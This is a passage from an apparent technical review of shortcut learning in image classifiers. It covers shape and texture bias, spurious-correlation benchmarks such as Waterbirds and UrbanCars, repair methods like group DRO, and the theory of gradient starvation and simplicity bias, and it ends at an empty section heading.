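Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images made 81% of its decisions by shape, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested the same design on stylised images, that figure was 10.0%. Training on ordinary ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn overall shape, because small details are often enough to classify the photographs.

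The paper's subtitle claims that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but the evidence for the accuracy part is weaker than it looks. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network they called Shape-ResNet on both kinds of image, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. It slightly beat a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet (76.7% against 76.1%) and clearly beat it at locating objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. But Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, later measured its share of shape decisions at 20.5%, against 21.4% for the standard network, so its better results didn't come from deciding by shape more often.

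Hermann and colleagues found that most of the texture preference seemed to come from data augmentation, which randomly alters training images. The standard recipe crops a random part of each image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and this often cuts off the object's outline. Using only central crops raised a ResNet-50's share of shape decisions from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, they used larger random crops and added colour distortion, blur and noise, which brought the share to 48.7%. Stronger alterations and longer training raised it to 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over this series.

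Changing the architecture mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, in which the network computes how much weight each position gives to its neighbours, produced a share of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a matched convolutional network. Architecture still had some effect, since AlexNet scored 28.2% and VGG-16 11.2% under identical cropping. Training without labels helped in some cases, and the best of those methods, SimCLR, reached 37.0%. But a network trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation probably accounts for most of SimCLR's improvement.

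Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, using either the shape or the texture as the label. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, so the convolutional design does not force a network to rely on texture.

### The dispute over texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict images were unfair. The "texture" in them also contained colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

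Their alternative is to remove one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and altered each in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroys its overall layout, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that spares strong edges weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

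| | Overall layout broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (a transformer, built on attention) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, with a transformer of the same size | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

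The 27.6 is hard to explain if the network relied on texture alone, because shuffled tiles keep their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended on local shape, and that the conflict test had made this look like a preference for texture.

But the table compares manipulations of unequal strength. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network would lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it relied on both cues equally. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the leftover features and the artefacts, but the claim in their title is stronger than these limitations justify. Their results and the cue-conflict results can both be correct, because they measure different things. A network may rely more on texture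 when the cues conflict and still need local shape to do well on ordinary photographs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, fault both approaches. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the original conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people often couldn't tell what the texture was meant to be. They also object to the ratio because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

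Another of their objections is that the conflict test considers only a network's scores for the 16 categories and ignores its other possible answers. This restriction did not create the lean towards texture, which is larger without it. The ImageNet-trained convolutional networks Kim and colleagues tested averaged 20% on shape and 30% on texture with the restriction, and 4% and 21% without it. The low scores without the restriction do support the complaint that the images are hard to recognise.

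The evidence still supports the narrower claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way depended much more than people do on small-scale detail, whether one calls that detail texture or local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows in the table show that this dependence was not a fixed property of the networks' design.

Later models come closer to people. In the table, CLIP nearly matches them when local shape is broken, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions is the reason. Captions may matter less than that, because DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained without them, kept 73.0%. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still relied mainly on texture on a small set of conflict images, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. That test also sets shape against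 texture, so some of Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to it.

### Birds, hair and cars

Conflict tests don't show how a network acquired its preference. To study that, researchers build or choose training data in which they know exactly how often a cue appears with each label.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

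They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label. Here the correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the data. About 14% of the 162,770 training images show blond women and about 1% (1,387 images) show blond men, so a network can learn to predict dark hair for men without using the hair itself.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, added a second cue. Each image in their UrbanCars collection shows a car, a background and an extra object, and the task is to tell "urban" cars such as sedans from "country" cars such as pickup trucks. Urban cars usually appear in settings such as alleys with objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in settings such as forest roads with animals such as cows. The background and the extra object each match the car's class in 95% of images, independently of each other. Of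 the 4,000 training images per class, both cues therefore match in 3,610, only one matches in 380, and neither matches in 10.

The results below for ordinary training come from Sagawa and colleagues for the first two datasets and from *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) for UrbanCars. The average weights each group by its frequency in the training data.

| Collection | Cue | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
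|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| UrbanCars | Background and extra object | 10 cars of each class with both cues wrong | 98.5% | 20.0% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group. They fitted the few exceptions to the shortcut without learning a rule that carried over to new exceptions.

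Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training also varies widely between studies. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped training early, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% with their own settings. Their average accuracies were 93.8% and 98.1%, a difference of about four points that would not reveal the 68-point difference in worst-group accuracy.

The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reports that ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.6% on UrbanCars. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car and 11.2 points lower when only the extra object did, but 69.2 points lower when both did. The network usually classified the car correctly as long as one cue still agreed with it, so a test that changed one cue at a time would have found only a moderate weakness.

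### Is it really the background?

Researchers who build their own data can vary the correlation and hold the rest constant. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. The birds and the network design were the same throughout, so the correlation must have caused the decline.

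They also trained a control network on birds against plain grey backgrounds, so it could not learn to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on the normal test images was 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does. A low worst-group score therefore doesn't prove shortcut learning by itself. The evidence for a shortcut here is the comparison with the network trained on balanced backgrounds, which reached 91.9%.

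### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a rule that fails on 1% of them costs little. Sagawa and colleagues tried to repair this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. For parameters $\theta$, loss $\ell$ and groups $g$ with $n_g$ examples each, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

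This objective measures a network by its performance on its worst group. In the cow-and-camel example, the rule "grass means cow" would be judged only on groups such as cows on sand, where it always fails. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights to scale the parameter updates.

Group DRO did little on its own, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so minimizing the highest group loss is no harder than minimizing the average. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA's worst group, whereas ordinary training with the same penalty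 reached 37.8%.

The next table gives results after tuning. The last row is from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose own baselines had worst-group accuracies of 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Sampling each group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
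| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Sampling the groups equally often achieves most of the gain, which suggests that knowing the groups matters more than the choice of objective. But on a language task, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, slightly below ordinary training, and 77.7% with group DRO. Every repair in the table also lowers average accuracy by a few points, because the cue was predictive on data like the training data.

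### The right feature was often there already

Retraining the last layer is the simplest of these repairs, and it reveals the most about what the network had already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer again from scratch on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. This worked as well as group DRO. Since the last layer only weights features that the earlier layers compute, those layers must already have represented the bird as well as the background.

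Removing the background supported the same conclusion. The network trained with a perfect correlation scored 38.4% on its worst group with normal backgrounds, but 94% when the test birds were shown on a plain grey background.

They then tried a harder case, with images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart, and the bottom half was something harder, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% on images where the halves disagreed. Yet a simple classifier using the networks' internal features could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy, except when the correlation was perfect and the bottom half was much harder than the digit, as with photographs of cars and trucks. Hermann and colleagues had found something similar for shape. A simple classifier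 using AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, although AlexNet itself mostly answered with the texture.

These results partly support the researchers who expected deep networks to learn the objects themselves. The networks often do learn them but give more weight to another cue. This makes the problem easier to fix than it might have been, but a network is no safer to use until it is fixed.

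Retraining only the last layer has limits. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this to a ResNet-50 with stylised images, its share of shape decisions rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81.4% they measured after full training on such images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

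### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has only one planted cue, unlike real photographs, which contain many cues. Li and colleagues used UrbanCars to test how methods for reducing shortcut learning handle two cues at once.

One method they tested, Just Train Twice, trains a first network briefly, assumes that the shortcut fails on the examples this network gets wrong, and gives those examples extra weight when training a second network. The figures below show how far accuracy fell when each cue was wrong.

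| Training | Background wrong | Extra object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass over the data | 8.1 points | 13.3 points | 37.6 points |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points | 52.1 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |

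With one pass, the network relied less on the background and slightly more on the extra object. With two passes, it relied less on the extra object and much more on the background. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. The comparison shouldn't be overstated, because both versions still did better than ordinary training when both cues were wrong (last column). But a developer who tested only the background after one pass would have concluded that the repair worked and missed the increased reliance on the extra object.

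In their own method, the Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues alter one cue at a time in the training images, train a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and combine the layers according to which kind of shift an image seems to show. To alter the UrbanCars images, they needed exact outlines of the cars and the extra objects so that they could cut these out and recombine them.

Li and colleagues also tested a cue that nobody had planted, the Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had found with heatmaps on ImageNet's "carton" images. When Li and colleagues overlaid similar characters on every ImageNet test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 points.

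Most of that fall probably isn't due to the shortcut. The probability the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points on average, so many of its new errors must have been other wrong answers. Characters across the middle of an image also cover part of the object. The choice of characters mattered too, since the six that Li and colleagues chose lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 27 points, whereas the Chinese numerals from one to six lowered it by about 6.

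Accuracy on real cartons is a better measure, because the characters should make cartons harder to recognise but instead made them easier. Accuracy rose by 40 points for the ResNet-50 and by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a 12-point rise is only six more cartons recognised. But carton images with such characters also appear in LAION, the training data of some of these versions, so the correlation persisted in a much larger dataset.

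### What a repair must be told

All of these repairs need information that ordinary training does without.

| Repair | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training image |
| Retraining the last layer | A smaller set with known groups, all equally common |
| Just Train Twice | Groups for the validation images, which are used to choose the settings |
| Last Layer Ensemble | A list of the shortcuts, and a way to alter each one in an image |
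| Right Reason ClArC | Examples with and without the cue |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher who can judge altered images |

In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared several of these methods under conditions closer to a hospital's, with little data, a very strong correlation and hardly any exceptions to it, even in the validation set. They tested group DRO and last-layer retraining against methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. Right Reason ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue, then retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters images slightly so that the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network must have been responding to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added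 to the training set with its original label.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It has an advantage when images that break the shortcut are rare, because it generates more of them, whereas last-layer retraining can use only as many images per group as the smallest group contains. These results call for some caution, partly because Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation. The method also relies on a teacher, which in practice would be a human expert. Experiments can instead use a model that is already free of the shortcut, which nobody with a real shortcut problem would have.

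Delzer and Bender also tried replacing hand-made group labels with labels from spectral relevance analysis, the heatmap-clustering method that had exposed the aeroplane padding. The method struggled when features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny, the cases where a repair is most needed. They add that earlier benchmarks gave mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

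Repair methods that receive no information about the shortcut do much worse than those that do. In the UrbanCars experiments of *Peel, Don't Whack*, ordinary training scored 20.0% on the worst group, and three such methods scored between about 23% and 32%. A fourth, Sebra, reached 60.3%, though its results varied widely between runs. With the shortcuts listed by hand, the paper's own method reached 94.1% on the worst group and 97.3% on average. Swapping only the background then changed the network's prediction for 1.0% of images, down from 22.9%.

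So the technical problem is nearly solved for shortcuts that people have already identified, at least in small collections like these, but finding them is still the hard part. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about what they are. This is unsurprising, because people decide which features are intended.

### How far the planted cues generalise

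Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% agreement between background and label in Waterbirds, and Li and colleagues copied it for UrbanCars. Neither figure estimates how closely backgrounds and labels are correlated in the datasets people actually use. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in only 240 of the 4,795 training images, 56 of which show waterbirds, so a network can classify nearly all the images correctly from the background alone and has few counterexamples to learn from. The resulting 60% shows what ordinary training can do under these conditions but doesn't measure how common they are.

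CelebA is better evidence on this point because its correlation is real, but researchers picked hair colour and gender because the two were linked. Researchers also chose texture as the rival to shape. Burgert and colleagues found that, compared with networks for everyday photographs, networks for satellite images depended more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour. In those fields, texture and colour are often features the network is meant to use, so researchers need to decide which features are intended there before applying a result about cats and elephants.

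## Theory: why training can favour a shortcut

A network can fit the exceptions to a shortcut in its training data and still fail on new exceptions, as happened on Waterbirds and CelebA. Theorists have worked out how this can happen, mostly by proving results about models much simpler than a modern network. The assumptions behind each result therefore matter as much as the result.

### Many rules fit the same data

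Many settings of a network's parameters usually fit the training examples equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. If some of these models use the bird and others use the background, a developer may get either kind. The outcome can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters.

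D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which barely changed the models' scores on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and then tested the models' behaviour in other ways. In all four areas, models that had looked equivalent behaved differently on these further tests.

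They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the cue does improve predictions on data like the training data. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, which implies that some reliance on a spurious cue can lower the error on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

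When a developer retrains the model, a structural failure should recur in every run, whereas underspecification should produce different faults in different runs. But underspecification can't explain why networks so often end up relying on the cue. For this to happen so often, training has to favour some rules over others, and a model with two inputs is enough to show how it can.

### A worked example with two features

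Let each example have a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The intended feature $x_1$ always equals the label. The cue $x_2$ has size 3. Its sign matches the label in 95% of examples (the typical ones) and is wrong in the other 5% (the exceptions). Logistic regression, which amounts to a network with one layer, computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the score's sign. The margin is

$$m = y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

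It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and each training step raises the weight $w_j$ by the step size times the average over all examples of

$$\frac{y\,x_j}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This average is the gradient with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the weight goes up.

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and the fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5 for every example. The gradient on the intended feature is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the cue it is 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. The cue is less reliable, but the model learns it almost three times as fast because it is bigger. (With a size of 1, the cue's gradient would be 0.45, and the model would learn the intended feature slightly faster.)

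| | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on intended feature | 0 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| Weight on cue | 0 | 1.35 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Margin on typical examples | 0 | 4.55 | 3.38 | 3.71 |
| Margin on exceptions | 0 | −3.55 | −1.17 | 0.03 |

After one step of size 1, the model classifies the typical examples correctly and the exceptions incorrectly, both with high confidence. The typical examples now have a loss near zero and contribute almost nothing to further learning, so the gradient on the intended feature has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06. If training stopped here, the model would have 95% accuracy but would base every decision on the cue.

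### Gradient starvation

This loss of learning signal is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the more exact definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

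The paper proves that starvation happens under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. The proof assumes two classes, weak coupling between the features, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its parameters throughout training. Under these assumptions the starvation lasts until the end of training, whereas in the worked example it eventually passes.

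A small experiment in the same paper shows that a slight change in the data can cause starvation. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points in the plane. After a slight shift in the points let a straight line just separate the classes, the network used only their horizontal position. Longer training and several standard adjustments made no difference. But ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable in use.

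### Why long training should fix it, and why it may not

In the worked example, the exceptions make up 5% of the data, but after the first step they supply about five-sixths of the gradient on the intended feature. They also push the cue's weight down. By step 23 the model classifies every example correctly, though it still gives the cue some weight.

With enough further training, the cue's influence would vanish. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on this loss gradually approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here it must satisfy

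$$w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$$

for the typical examples and the exceptions respectively. The shortest solution is $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$, which ignores the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the same observation about an abstract version of the cow-and-camel problem, and ask why real classifiers rely on the background anyway.

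Part of the answer is that real inputs contain more than two features. Every photograph has incidental details that no other photograph shares, and a model can use these to memorise it. Suppose the worked example has 100 training examples, five of them exceptions, and each gets a private input that is 10 for that example and 0 for all the others. Using only the intended feature still works and costs a squared length of 1. The model could instead put a weight of 1/3 on the cue, which gives the exceptions a margin of −1, and then repair each exception with a weight of size 0.2 on its private input. That costs only

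$$\frac{1}{9} + 5 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.31$$

The maximum-margin solution now gives the intended feature and the cue equal weights of about 0.21. The model classifies every training example correctly. A new exception has no memorised detail to offset the cue, so its margin is 0.21 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.42, and the model gets it wrong. Training for longer doesn't help any more, because it only brings the model closer to this solution.

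The result depends on how much memorising adds to the squared length. If the private inputs had size 1, repairing the five exceptions would add 20, and training would favour the intended feature.

### Memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, proved a result of this kind for models with more parameters than they need to fit every training example. In their setting, the intended feature is noisy and the cue is nearly noise-free. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses the intended feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, which is a larger number if exceptions are rare enough.

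The theorem applies only when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. It assumes at most one exception in every 2,001 examples and at least 100 exceptions, so the dataset must have over 200,000 examples. If the classifier has enough noise inputs to memorise with, it gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. Without noise inputs, and with each group given equal weight in the loss, that group's error can stay below a quarter. Waterbirds has about one exception in 20, far outside the theorem's range. Simulations with one exception in ten showed the same pattern, but when the groups were equally large, adding parameters reduced the worst-group error instead.

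The theory also helps explain why group DRO did so little on its own. In these linear models, giving the exceptions more weight in the loss doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, but removing typical examples does, because a model that uses the intended feature then has fewer of them to memorise.

The assumption that the intended feature is noisy is questionable for photographs, since a person's hair colour is usually easy to see. Puli, Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). Their setting is close to the worked example, with an intended feature that always equals the label, a cue of size 10 that agrees with it 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but only about 30% of new examples in which the cue was misleading.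 When they reversed the correlation between cue and label in the test data, accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

This model had only 300 parameters for its 1,000 examples, so it was not overparameterised, but it had to memorise only the hundred or so exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the intended feature under three main conditions: fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the model has far more inputs than there are exceptions, and the cue is large enough. If exceptions accumulate while the number of inputs stays fixed, the second condition eventually fails. The theorem then gives no reason to expect a shortcut, which is some support for the hope that broad data helps. But developers usually enlarge models and datasets together, and the theorem doesn't establish what happens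 in that case.

### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, "size" stands for how easily the model can use a feature. In a deep network, a feature can also be hard to use because extracting it takes a complicated calculation. The tendency to learn simple rules first, or to learn only simple rules, is called simplicity bias. Researchers had mostly welcomed it as one reason networks with millions of parameters don't overfit more than they do.

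Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify with it. They considered two features that each predict the label perfectly, one needing a single piece and the other needing two, and proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the simpler one. The theorem assumes that only the first layer's weights are trained, that training is brief, and that the data are of a particular synthetic kind, with the number of examples in a specified range.

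In experiments that went beyond the theorem, they trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complicated ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, and scrambling all the others had no effect on accuracy. The researchers then changed the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and left the complicated ones perfect. The networks scored between 94% and 95% on new data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Without the simple feature in the data, the same networks learned the complicated ones and reached 100%.

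In that experiment, the shortcut lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data, but a developer who saw only a score of 95% would have no reason to suspect that 100% was possible. The networks reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples on which the simple feature failed.

It's less clear how far this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations had to use partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but their results are again for networks with one hidden layer.

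### Which cue do networks pick?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the preference directly by training networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When those features were colour and shape, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly. When they were shape and texture, the networks represented shape more clearly. The order was the same before training, when a simple classifier could identify colour best, then shape, then texture, from the activity of a network with random parameters.

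So the networks here preferred shape to texture, whereas ImageNet networks preferred texture in conflict tests. This is another sign that the preference depends on the images.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested how strongly a network favours easy features over more reliable ones. They used strings of 32 binary digits, with an easy feature that a single layer could extract and a hard one that required combining digits. The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but a five-layer network favoured the easy one even when it was correct only 80% of the time.

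Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three quite different kinds of network on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. For all three kinds, close to 100% of answers matched the colour cue, and this barely changed over ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, the networks relied on size instead.

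To explain the order, they estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network of one design that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Complexity matches preference well, but this is partly because the estimate measures how easily a network can fit the cue. The match would be more convincing if complexity were measured without using networks.

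The same study found a less clear result with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but the three cues together couldn't account for their accuracy, so they must also have been using something that nobody had labelled.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a stronger correlation between cue and label helped, although all of the above suggests it should make things worse. They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the cue gave the right answer, then tested the models only on examples where it gave the wrong one. A run counted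 as a success if the model got all 2,048 of these right at any check during training.

| Share of training examples where the cue is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 0.70 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer models behaved as expected from the theory above. The two-layer models did better as the training data became more misleading.

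Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. At a share of 0.90, the model quickly learns the cue, and the examples that fit it stop contributing to training. The model still gets the exceptions wrong, so they keep producing large gradients. In the two-layer, two-head models, the average gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the other examples by the end of training. In successful runs, attention first concentrated on the largest number, then moved away from it as the model learned to compute the true answer.

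This is the same arithmetic as in the worked example, where the exceptions also came to dominate the gradient after one step. But that gradient can have different effects, either teaching a model the intended rule or making it memorise the exceptions. Here a small model would have had to memorise about 1,600 exceptions, so the rule may have been easier to learn. The evidence for the mechanism is correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge, since they observed these changes but did not intervene to produce them.

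The 0% at 0.50 reflects a failure to learn the rule. For a question with two answers, a cue that is right half the time carries no information, so these models had no shortcut to learn. Whether a sum is odd or even is hard to learn because changing any one number by 1 changes the answer. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in every run at 0.50. The finding is therefore weak evidence against balancing data when a network can learn the intended feature without help, as with the birds in Waterbirds.

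Other results in the study also show that the larger models' advantage isn't general. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at 0.90, but 15 of those later slid back towards the shortcut. In another of the study's tasks, a one-layer model beat every two-layer model.

### Changing the conditions

If models prefer a cue because training rewards large margins, a different loss should weaken that preference. Puli and colleagues tried losses that stop rewarding an example once its margin passes a threshold, which encourages equal margins on all examples. In the two-feature example, equal margins require $w_1 + 3w_2 = w_1 - 3w_2$, so the cue's weight, $w_2$, must be zero. They prove the same for their version with noise inputs, as long as there are fewer inputs than training examples. These losses also reduced shortcut learning in real image and language networks, where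 that condition usually fails and the proof doesn't apply.

The remedy needs no labels for the cue, but it assumes that the intended feature determines the label and that the cue sometimes fails. If every waterbird in the training data were on water, a model could achieve equal margins using the background alone. In the skin cancer example, the ink may carry information that the photograph lacks, in which case the intended feature does not fully determine the label.

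Nagarajan and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature is perfectly predictive and easy to use. They trace reliance on the cue to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation can create, and find no reliance when both are absent. One kind affects where the maximum-margin solution lies, as memorising did above, and the other affects how slowly training converges to that solution.

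In theory, then, training tends to favour shortcuts under particular conditions. The theory doesn't show that shortcuts are inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that depth makes a network immune. The conditions involve quantities such as the size of a cue and the difficulty of memorising an exception, which a researcher can set in a synthetic dataset but can't determine directly from a collection of photographs.

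## Comparisons of many models: whether scale and broad pretraining remove shortcuts

Researchers can test whether larger or more broadly trained models rely less on shortcuts by comparing many models on the same distribution-shifted test. The results conflict, partly because of how researchers built the tests.

### The case that scale helps

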